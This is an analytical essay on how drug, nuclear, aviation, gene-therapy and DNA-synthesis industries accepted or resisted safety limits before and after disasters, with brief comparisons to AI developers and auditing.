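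The nerve damage was a more obvious reason to act, and acting on it required no new science. Voss described his patients to a neurological congress in April 1960, and other doctors then came forward with similar cases. Anderson reports 477 cases of phocomelia in West Germany in 1961 alone. Thalidomide does its damage in the early weeks of pregnancy, so a withdrawal in the summer of 1960 would have spared most of those children. It would have meant giving up a popular product because of fairly few reports, but that was reasonable to ask for a sleeping pill with plenty of alternatives on sale.

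### Why a safety disaster led to a rule about effectiveness

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, and several of them dealt with what had gone wrong in the American trials. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to give the FDA a detailed plan, the results of earlier studies and the qualifications of its investigators. It then had to monitor the trials and keep reporting what it found. Investigators had to agree in writing to record the drug supplies they received and the people they gave them to. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could start once a deadline had passed.

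The most far-reaching change required companies to prove that a new drug worked. This requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug was an effective sedative. Doctors use it today, with strict precautions against pregnancy, for a complication of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

The rule came out of a separate campaign by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry, largely over its prices. He had introduced a bill that, by his own account, was losing momentum, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill. The resulting outrage helped to pass provisions that had little to do with birth defects. Disasters often create a brief majority for action, and legislators who already have a bill are best placed to use it.

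There is still a good safety argument for asking whether a drug works. In advice printed in Hansard (1962), Britain's medical advisers wrote that November that doctors can tolerate frequent side effects in a drug that may cure cancer, but no significant toxicity in a new sleeping pill when many less toxic ones exist. A reviewer who may consider only the risks cannot make that comparison. But proving effectiveness takes more time and money, and Tantibanchachai reports that average yearly approvals of new drugs fell from about 46 to about 16 in the decade following the rule.

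### Britain's voluntary committee

Britain also had a thalidomide disaster, but at first it passed no law. A group of eight advisers under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead firmly rejected having a central authority test new drugs, and left testing to the companies. In 1963 the majority recommended that health ministers appoint a Committee on Safety of Drugs to review the companies' evidence. Submission would be voluntary, and if a company ignored the Committee's advice, ministers would inform doctors.

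The group's two pharmacists, John Grosset and Sir Hugh Linstead, who was also a member of Parliament, dissented and asked for early legislation. They thought the scheme relied on every company's cooperation, had only a few weak sanctions, and would create an "appearance of safety without the reality." They listed eight gaps. For example, a company could win approval for one use of a drug and then recommend it to doctors for another, or change the formula after approval. Nobody would control the manufacture of most drugs. According to Hansard (1963), the government answered that it was already reviewing the law with a view to legislation, but that this was bound to take time and safety should not wait.

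The Committee started work on January 1, 1964, under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh professor of therapeutics. Ministers chose the members, mostly practicing doctors who served without pay, so the industry was not regulating itself. But companies accepted the Committee's review voluntarily. Two trade associations promised that none of their members would put a new drug into clinical trials or on the market without its approval.

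Mansel-Jones (1971), the Committee's medical assessor, describes how the system worked in *Drug Safety Control in the United Kingdom*. Before a clinical trial, the Committee reviewed the drug's chemistry and the animal tests, including tests for birth defects. Before sale, it compared the results in patients with the company's proposed use. Once the drug was on sale, it collected doctors' reports of suspected harm. Two-thirds of its full-time staff of nine doctors and three pharmacists worked on applications.

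They did much of this by telephone. An assessor who found a submission unsatisfactory could call the company's medical director that day instead of waiting for the next meeting and sending an official letter. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), an article defending the scheme, puts the average time for a marketing decision at under three months. It calls this far shorter than in any country with comparably sophisticated controls.

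The Committee received 6,054 applications. Fitzgerald reports that it approved 4,935 and refused 254, while companies withdrew or did not pursue 621. The remaining 244 were still waiting when the scheme ended. The Committee refused only about 4 percent, but Wilson explains that a company short of evidence usually withdrew before the Committee could turn it down. Refusals and withdrawals together make up about one in seven applications, though some companies probably withdrew for commercial reasons.

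R. D. Mann, a historian of drug regulation whom Fitzgerald quotes, argues that unless the Committee was grossly overcautious, its refusals must have protected the public. This is plausible but hard to check, partly because the Committee did not disclose its decisions on drugs that never went on sale. Dunlop thought the refusals were a fairly minor part of its work. He put more weight on persuading companies to change their plans, moderate their advertising or warn doctors about unexpected reactions.

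Few companies broke the agreement. In July 1965 Robinson, by then minister of health, told Parliament that five drugs from five manufacturers seemed to have gone on sale without clearance, apparently through misunderstandings. The Committee had since cleared three of them, and the other two were no longer on sale (Hansard, 1965). Fitzgerald finds only three occasions from 1964 to 1971 when the Committee had to report a company to ministers, perhaps because that count leaves out misunderstandings. Five months before announcing the five cases, Robinson had called the possibility of a public statement against a company "a very powerful sanction" (Hansard, 1965). But he declined to name the five drugs or their makers, saying that it would be "invidious." He may have been right, if the mistakes were honest. But we can learn little from these cases about how well the sanction would have worked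 against a company that meant to defy the Committee.

The Committee's most lasting achievement was a system for reporting harm after a drug went on sale, which Britain still uses. The Committee gave every doctor and dentist reply-paid yellow cards for describing suspected reactions, and it received about 24,000 reports from 1965 to 1971. Because of what the Committee called "gross under-reporting," the reports could raise suspicion about a drug but could not show how often it did harm. The cards did let doctors report to someone other than the manufacturer, an option Voss and McBride had lacked.

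Companies generally did what the Committee asked about drugs already on sale. Sir Keith Joseph, then the responsible minister, said that over the previous five years neither the Committee nor its statutory successor had recommended completely withdrawing any product referred to them. They had recommended restrictions on sale, warnings and narrower uses, and the companies accepted every recommendation, according to Hansard (1972). Companies also withdrew some products after informal talks with the staff, but the government had no precise figures for these.

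The Spectator was too generous when it claimed in 1970 that the Committee had not made a single important mistake. Asthma deaths rose sharply in Britain in the mid-1960s as patients used strong isoprenaline inhalers, and the Committee did not warn doctors until 1967. Practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in 1970, later turned out to injure the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients. Legal powers might not have helped in either case, because the main difficulty was recognizing the harm.

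### Why Parliament replaced it

Linstead and Grosset had been too pessimistic about cooperation, but they were largely right about the gaps. The Committee acknowledged that it had little or no control over labels, drugs on sale before 1964, or whether drugs worked. It did not inspect factories either. Robinson admitted in May 1965 that, for most drugs, the law gave him no direct way to make manufacturers build adequate quality checks into production (Hansard, 1965). Mansel-Jones adds that small firms could claim to meet official standards without any independent check.

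In its report for 1965, the Committee itself asked for its arrangements to be made permanent in law, although it said that the manufacturers' cooperation had kept the lack of legal powers from hampering its work. Robinson had attacked the voluntary plan while in opposition, and in February 1968 he introduced the bill to replace it. According to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, he told the Commons that the bill would have been worse without the Committee's four years of experience, which had shown in particular how much flexibility the reviewers needed.

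The Medicines Act 1968 required a certificate for a clinical trial and a license to market a new medicine. Manufacturers and wholesalers also needed licenses, and inspectors would visit the factories. Advertisements had to agree with the license, which addressed the dissenters' worry that a company could clear a drug for one use and promote it for another. The Act also gave companies formal rights that the earlier voluntary scheme, which worked by telephone, had not offered. A company facing refusal could put its case to the expert committee, and then to a new Medicines Commission, before ministers decided.

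The Act's licensing rules came into force only on September 1, 1971, almost three years after it passed. Medicines already on sale received "licenses of right," which let companies keep selling them without further scrutiny until officials could review them. Waiting for a complete law would therefore have left Britain without any general review of new drugs for nearly eight more years, which strongly supports the government's answer to the dissenters.

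Some people thought the change was a mistake. The Spectator called it an expensive way of doing what the Committee already did well. More than a decade later, Hartley and Maynard (1982), weighing the costs and benefits of drug regulation, were still willing to discuss a return to a voluntary scheme. By then the government had cut the delays to clinical trials by exempting suitable trials from the certificate.

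### Why British companies cooperated

Companies had a strong reason to cooperate with the Committee, because they expected a law if they didn't. Wilson describes legislation as the last thing they wanted, and The Spectator adds that open defiance would have forced the government to introduce it. These are the opinions of journalists friendly to the scheme and aren't backed by company records, but they fit the timing, since the government had announced in 1963 that it was working on legislation. Ignoring the Committee would have strengthened the case for a strict law, and companies could hope that cooperating would delay the law or make it more lenient.

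A warning to doctors was a greater threat to a drug company under the National Health Service than it would be in most markets. The Service paid for most prescribed medicines. In *A new look at Medicine and Politics 6*, Powell (1966), the former minister who had set up the Committee, describes the state's commitment to supply these medicines as open-ended. Patients could not buy a new prescription drug without a doctor's signature, so a company could expect to lose sales quickly if ministers told doctors that it had ignored the Committee.

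It also helped that fairly few companies developed new drugs and that two associations could speak for them. Because its rivals had also promised to submit their drugs, a company did not have to fear losing the market to one that skipped review. According to Hansard (1963), many bodies representing doctors and the drug industry already favored an independent committee by January 1963. Dunlop recalled that in the emotional atmosphere after thalidomide, companies were "quite glad to share some of the responsibility" for safety. A quick, confidential review by respected doctors suited an industry that had just lost the public's trust.

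Other industries have some of these advantages, but seldom all of them. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so it should be possible to bring them together. However, they sell to businesses and individuals around the world, without a national health service to pay for the product or a doctor to approve each purchase. Companies that make DNA to order also have private and foreign customers, though the 2025 executive order on DNA screening was meant to give public research funders part of the health service's role. A drug is also easier to review than many other products, because it has a fixed formula and a stated use. Linstead and Grosset worried about companies that changed the formula after approval, and software companies routinely make equivalent changes to their products.

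The British scheme also depended on the disaster that came before it. Companies accepted the Committee after thousands of children had been injured, when the public was alarmed and ministers were preparing a law. Their record from 1964 to 1971 is good evidence that voluntary review can work for several years under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that companies would have agreed to the same review in 1957, when thalidomide went on sale and most people thought it was a harmless sleeping pill.

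## What does restriction after a disaster cost, and what does it prevent?

British drug companies accepted voluntary review partly because they expected a law if they refused. People who want developers to accept limits today often similarly warn that companies that resist modest rules now will face much harsher ones after a disaster. This warning matters to a manager only if a disaster happens, lawmakers respond with real restrictions, and those restrictions hurt the manager's own company more than the early limits would have. The history of several industries suggests that each of these steps is uncertain, and that much of the burden falls on other people.

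### How often disasters change the law

Nobody has a reliable count of how often disasters lead to new restrictions, but political scientists have compared cases. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined what followed American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes attracted just as much attention but led to less new policy because, Birkland argued, no organized group of experts was pressing for particular reforms. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant mostly hardened an existing dispute between supporters and opponents of nuclear power.

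In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, the historian Balleisen (2014) distinguishes "significant" changes from "cosmetic" ones. Significant change is more likely if the harm is severe, the villains and victims are obvious, people think the same thing could happen to them, and the government had already worked on reforms that stalled. Even then, it often takes a decade or more. Balleisen raises the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, which killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill, as a possible case of limited change. The government suspended deepwater drilling for some months and reorganized the responsible agency, but Congress passed no comprehensive law on drilling safety.

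*Policy Shock*, a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes a similar range of responses, from gestures that hide inaction to tighter standards. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), cites an extensive literature on how disasters stimulate regulation. Most of that research starts with famous crises, and fewer historians study accidents that changed nothing. The research is therefore more useful for explaining why some disasters lead to laws than for estimating how many do.

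Kefauver's drug bill was one such stalled reform, and Congress was also considering drug-safety legislation before the 1937 sulfanilamide poisonings. A company that wants to know what restrictions might follow an accident should probably look at the bills already stuck in committee.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost to patients

The 1962 drug law, which required companies to prove that new drugs worked, is the best-studied case of restriction after a disaster. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to measure what the law cost patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug made from a single compound that nobody has sold before.

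To find out whether the number of new drugs would have fallen anyway, Peltzman built a model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market. He measured market size by prescriptions sold and spending on doctors, and fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

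Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been worth having. He reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs with exaggerated claims, doctors would have learned from experience and prescribed them less. He compared demand for new drugs in their first year on the market with demand four years after introduction. Demand for drugs introduced before the law hardly fell, and demand for those introduced afterwards held up little better. He concluded that patients had been wasting very little money on ineffective drugs.

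Peltzman measured the loss in dollars of consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. He estimated that patients lost $300 to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they saved only $100 to $150 million by avoiding ineffective drugs, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that. He compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year, or $250 to $500 million.

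These figures leave out safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, that study compared the harm from an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major medical advances. Seidman calls it highly speculative, because nobody knows how many drug disasters would have happened without the law. Katz's *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007) reports that Peltzman estimated a two-year delay in treatments for heart disease and cancer would lead to more than 100,000 deaths.

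### The replies to Peltzman

One objection is that the decline began before the law. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 but only 27 in the last year before the law took effect. Peltzman attributes this earlier fall to market conditions, and his model predicts a recovery that did not happen. But he fitted the model to fifteen years of data, which is a weak basis for forecasting the next eight. Katz cites the economic historian Peter Temin, who argued that the law took effect too gradually to have caused the drop in the early 1960s.

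Others replied that the missing drugs were mostly ineffective or unimportant. Peltzman's own figures partly support this. He counted the drugs in the American Medical Association's evaluations that seemed ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, and found 16 of 80 from 1960–62 but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. If the same proportions applied to all new drugs, the number of worthwhile ones still fell from about 33 a year to about 15. The law may have screened out some bad drugs, but this cannot explain most of the decline.

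The most serious challenge to blaming the 1962 law for the fall in new American drugs came from the FDA's commissioner. He pointed out in the 1970s that drug approvals had also fallen in England, France and Germany, and argued that researchers were running out of easy discoveries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, tested this by comparing the United States with Britain. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per million dollars of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the 1962 law, the law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. The paper's more careful estimates are that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3.

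For most of that period, Britain relied on the voluntary Committee on Safety of Drugs. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in British research productivity when the Committee began work. With only eleven years of data they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result fits the view that voluntary review harmed research less than the American law did.

The British comparison doesn't separate the law's effects from those of everything else that happened in America, but it should remove much of the effect of thalidomide, which had frightened doctors and companies in both countries. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs after 1962 even if the FDA's entire staff had "gone fishing" for a couple of years. Some of what Peltzman blamed on restriction was therefore probably caused by the disaster.

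Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, does not think doctors and patients can learn a drug's value by using it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021), he says that even a patient who recovers often cannot tell whether the drug was responsible. Sustained sales over four years are therefore poor evidence that a drug works. Carpenter also thinks that, without compulsory approval, companies would have little reason to run randomized trials and could rely on advertising to enter the market instead. Katz makes the related argument that government approval assures buyers of a drug's quality and so makes good new drugs more valuable to their developers.

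Carpenter gives two examples of what happens when people doubt a regulator's review. The FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, over the objections of its advisory committee, and many insurers refused to pay for it. In the summer of 2020, the agency lost public trust while under pressure to speed up COVID-19 treatments, and surveys showed that willingness to be vaccinated fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. The eteplirsen case is the stronger evidence, since insurers are informed buyers. The surveys came during a bitter presidential campaign, so it is hard to know how much the FDA's conduct contributed to the drop.

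Carpenter accepts that the FDA was probably too slow to allow COVID-19 tests. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits." But haste has risks. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were three times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs approved at other times.

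The 1962 law probably made new drugs much more expensive to develop. Patients also waited for medicines that were available elsewhere. A University of Rochester team reported in Regulation's *Rx* (1979) that, in nine areas of medicine, three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and early 1979. Peltzman also concluded that patients lost more than they gained, but this is much less certain. It depends on how well doctors could judge drugs for themselves and on how many disasters the law prevented, and his 1973 study did not measure the latter at all.

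### Reactor shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within months, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors, although none had been in an accident or faced a comparable tsunami risk.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They concluded that the benefits of the phase-out could exceed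 its costs only if policymakers greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

These estimates compare the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running, which may not have been the realistic alternative. In 2002, German legislators had voted to phase out nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010. Some of the eight would have closed fairly soon under the older plan. After Fukushima, the government returned to a policy that many Germans already wanted, so the reaction to the disaster did not cause all of these deaths.

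After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) tested whether cold weather killed more people in regions where prices had risen more. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28 percent of Japan's population. The evacuation around the plant caused 1,232 deaths, according to an estimate they cite, and radiation killed few people, if any.

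Japan had a better reason than Germany to stop its reactors, at least for a time, because the accident had exposed weaknesses in Japan's own safety rules. Closing the plants only long enough to inspect them and strengthen their defenses would have been easier to justify than keeping most of them closed for years. The two studies show that replacing a dangerous technology can also kill people, usually in ways that attract far less attention than a meltdown, but they do not show that the restrictions prevented no harm.

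### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger died at 18 in September 1999 during a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had an inherited liver disorder that he was controlling with drugs and diet. Researchers injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he suffered a massive immune reaction. Investigators later found that earlier volunteers had shown signs of liver damage that should have stopped the trial, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after a similar treatment.

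The trial's leader, James Wilson, had founded a company that helped fund his institute, and both he and the university held shares in it. The FDA suspended the institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000. Other groups, including the drug company Schering-Plough, paused work with similar viruses. When NIH asked researchers for their records from trials using this type of virus, they disclosed 691 serious adverse events. The rules required them to report these events promptly, but they had done so for only 39.

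The losses from this reaction are harder to measure than the losses from closing a reactor. The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database of trials lists roughly 115 new gene therapy trials worldwide in 1999 and a little under 100 in 2000, and the annual number stayed near 100 for much of the following decade. The field's rapid growth clearly stalled, but trials continued. These counts don't isolate the effect of Gelsinger's death, because biotechnology shares crashed in 2000 and several children in a French gene therapy trial developed leukemia soon afterwards.

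Patients with inherited diseases may have waited longer for treatment. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, and a 2005 settlement with the government barred Wilson for a time from leading human trials. Some of the delay was useful, though, because Wilson turned to safer viruses and his laboratory discovered one that doctors now use to treat spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that often kills infants. If researchers had followed the existing reporting rules, they might have learned of the danger without a death and avoided most of the restrictions that followed.

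### How airlines learned from crashes

Commercial aviation shows that rules made after accidents can work very well. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes similar licensing for AI, counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication, despite more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Even after that crash, flying on an American airline was far safer than in the 1970s.

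One reason is the quality of the investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of a crash and recommends changes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the rules and licenses the aircraft. NTSB investigators can therefore criticize the regulator as well as the airline. American law also keeps the board's conclusions on cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate.

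The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system for such mistakes. NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report to the agency that can punish them.

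Restrictions in aviation are also usually easy to reverse. In March 2019 regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. Germany's closed reactors, by contrast, never reopened. But the system also failed in the case of the MAX. After the first crash, the FAA allowed the aircraft to keep flying even though its own analysts had estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more could crash over the fleet's lifetime.

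Because there are millions of flights a year, aviation regulators can also find out fairly soon whether a new rule works. The operators of a few hundred nuclear reactors, which seldom have serious accidents, may wait decades for comparable evidence. Aviation's record therefore strongly supports independent investigation and sharing reports of near misses, but it gives weaker support for waiting for an accident before imposing restrictions in industries where accidents are rare and very large.

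### Who pays for the disaster and the restriction

The costs fall on four groups, and a company that fears restriction has reason to think about only some of them.

| Who bears the cost | Thalidomide | Fukushima | Jesse Gelsinger's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or operator | Grünenthal lost its drug and paid 100 million marks in a 1970 settlement | The plant's owner, Tepco, came under state control | The university paid about $517,000 to settle with the government |
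| Other firms | All American drug makers had to prove that new drugs worked | German utilities lost reactors, and later received about €2.4 billion | Companies using similar viruses paused their trials |
| Users | Fewer new drugs, and longer waits for them | Higher electricity prices and dirtier air | Probably a longer wait for treatment |
| Victims of the disaster | More than 10,000 children born with injuries | More than 100,000 people who had to leave their homes | Gelsinger and his family |

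A manager will worry about the developer's losses and, if a rival causes the disaster, about other firms' losses. Victims' losses affect the company's accounts only as far as courts make it pay. Patients who never receive a drug because nobody developed it cannot sue anyone. Peltzman thought the 1962 law had cost patients hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but he concluded that it had not hurt drug producers overall. If he was right, fear of such a law would have given companies little reason to prevent the disaster that led to it.

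Established companies may even gain from restrictions. Katz notes that safety requirements can keep out competitors, including makers of cheaper generic drugs, and that low-quality products are the least likely to pass the tests. A large company with many lawyers and testing staff may prefer a strict law to a market full of careless rivals.

The warning about harsher limits may not persuade a manager, because the outcome it describes may seem unlikely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious accident somewhere in the industry over the next ten years, a 50 percent chance that lawmakers would respond with real restrictions, and a 50 percent chance that those restrictions would cost the company more than accepting limits now. The chance that the company would face these more costly restrictions is then 5 percent. If a rival is as likely as the company to cause the accident, accepting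 limits when rivals do not would reduce that chance only a little. Germany closed reactors after Fukushima even though the utilities that owned them had not caused the accident, and regardless of those utilities' own safety records.

The warning is more convincing when a company dominates its industry, when the public would blame it for any accident, or when legislators have a strict bill ready. Otherwise it suits a whole industry better than a single firm. Even then, it gives companies no reason to care about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

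### Disasters too large to learn from

Waiting can be reasonable when the harm is moderate. Suppose a technology has a one-in-50 chance of an accident each year, and a rule costing $10 million a year would cut that chance by 90 percent. Legislators who wait for the first accident save $500 million on average, but an early rule would have prevented 90 percent of the expected damage over the same period. If an accident does $200 million of damage, the rule would prevent an expected $180 million, so waiting is cheaper. If an accident does $20 billion of damage, the rule would prevent an expected $18 billion, which is far more than waiting saves.

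This sum leaves out the value of what legislators learn from an accident, which may let them write a better rule. But they can use the lesson only if enough people and institutions survive to apply it and the danger can still be stopped. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX, and an AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but there is no similar way to stop an escaped virus or a model already published for anyone to download.

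A long period without accidents is also weak evidence that such a technology is safe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 100, there is about a 90 percent chance of getting through the first ten years without one. Companies and legislators would probably see no catastrophe in those years whether the yearly risk was one in 100 or one in a million.

The alternative is to learn from smaller failures, as aviation does with near misses. For AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors monitor systems continuously and conduct reviews after serious incidents and major releases. Companies would have to disclose those incidents, and even compulsory reporting can fail. Gene therapy researchers were required to report serious incidents but reported only 39 of 691 on time. Small failures may also have different causes from the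 worst ones. A laboratory can learn about torn gloves and faulty air filters without finding out whether one of its experiments could start a pandemic. For such dangers, developers and governments have to base limits on forecasts and accept that some will prove unnecessary.

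## Have biotechnology companies accepted limits first written for public scientists?

In 1974, molecular biologists accepted a limit on gene splicing because of predicted risks, before it had harmed anyone. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists seem to have kept to this pause for seven months, until the Asilomar meeting in February 1975. The roughly 150 people there, most of them academics, replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk, and kept a few experiments off limits.

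The pause barely affected companies, because hardly any of them did such work. Genentech, the first firm set up to exploit gene splicing, was founded in April 1976. Two months later NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and NIH (1976) said it expected other laboratories to adopt them too. Companies had to decide whether to follow them, and have since faced similar decisions about mail-order DNA and editing human embryos.

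### Gene splicing

The 1976 guidelines required physical containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air for the riskiest work, and biological containment, which meant using weakened microbes unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They banned some work altogether, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. The most awkward rule for manufacturers restricted cultures larger than ten liters, a volume that is plenty for research but far too small for making a drug.

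Congress considered extending the guidelines to industry. In 1977 members introduced more than a dozen bills, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the work regardless of who funded it. Much of the opposition came from university scientists, the same group that had written the original limits. They feared that Congress would write the rules into law just as new evidence suggested that scientists had exaggerated the danger. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn and none of the others passed, so the scientists' opposition helped keep the limits from binding companies.

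Some local governments acted instead. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a containment laboratory, the city council asked for a halt to the riskier work in the summer of 1976, and a panel of residents studied the risks. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, compulsory for everyone in Cambridge. It tightened the rules for companies in 1981. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, opened laboratories there soon afterwards and many others followed, so the binding rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

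Elsewhere, companies could register voluntarily. A company set up a biosafety committee like a university's, sent NIH details of its projects, and asked for approval wherever a grant holder would need it. NIH formalized the scheme in 1980, and the guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance. Many companies took part, and nobody has traced an outbreak to their gene-splicing work. But NIH relied on what they submitted, because it had no general right to inspect their laboratories. The companies' record may look good partly because few outsiders could have discovered a breach. Some university breaches did come to light, including one in early 1977, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified.

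Companies objected more to disclosure than to containment. In most countries an inventor cannot patent something that is already public. In *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, Whale (1977) warned that a law without specific protection for confidential information would essentially eliminate the prospect of patents. Whale also thought it was a mistake to rely on the trade-secret exemption in freedom-of-information law. The government largely accepted the concern about patents in a scheme that could grant them up to six months sooner. According to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, applicants doing gene-splicing research had to certify that they followed the NIH guidelines, except for any parts that would make them lose proprietary or patent rights. NIH later promised confidentiality to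 registered companies, which settled much of the dispute in the companies' favor.

The limits became a serious burden in the race to make human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because work with the human gene required such strict containment. Genentech and its partners at a California hospital lawfully avoided that requirement by building the gene from chemicals. To manufacture insulin, Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly then needed to grow bacteria in volumes far above ten liters. They asked NIH for permission and got it. NIH later left most such decisions to the companies' own biosafety committees.

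Meanwhile, NIH was relaxing the rules for everyone. Researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus rarely infected mice. Years of experiments had caused no known illness. By the early 1980s, most of the work needed no special approval. The relaxation was probably justified, but it makes the case less informative because companies never had to follow an expensive limit for long.

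### Mail-order DNA

Companies that make DNA to order wrote much of their own code, although governments influenced it from the start. A 2004 American law made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and DNA makers worried that they might break it unknowingly by filling an order. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a London house. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think DNA makers probably took the story as a warning of the trouble they would all face if someone used mail-order DNA to do harm. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonize their safeguards and lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium depended on volunteers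 and eventually lapsed.

By 2009 a group of German gene synthesis firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine any worrying order. That year GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a fully automated check against a preselected list that they would continually update, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many firms already did better, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. In November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review, much as the German code did. This is good evidence that companies will sometimes accept the more expensive rule without a legal duty. They were not acting entirely independently of the government, though, which had been working on guidance since 2007 and published a draft eight days after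 the IGSC was founded.

Members of the IGSC compare each order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and with at least one large public database. If the software finds a match, an expert accepts the order, refuses it or asks for more information about the customer. Members also check customers' names against government lists. They agree to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, and keep records for eight years.

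The trade publication GEN reported in 2009 that the five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes. People still quote that share, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes it as the consortium's own estimate, and nobody knows how much DNA companies sell without screening. The share also measures sales rather than the number of suppliers. The biosecurity organization IBBIS has identified more than 700 companies in 81 countries that supply synthetic DNA or RNA or the machines to make it, while the consortium had 23 members in 2022. A buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier, so the number of companies outside the agreement matters more than their share of the market.

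Companies outside the consortium can choose whether to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The consortium includes large Chinese companies such as BGI, though China has no national policy on screening.

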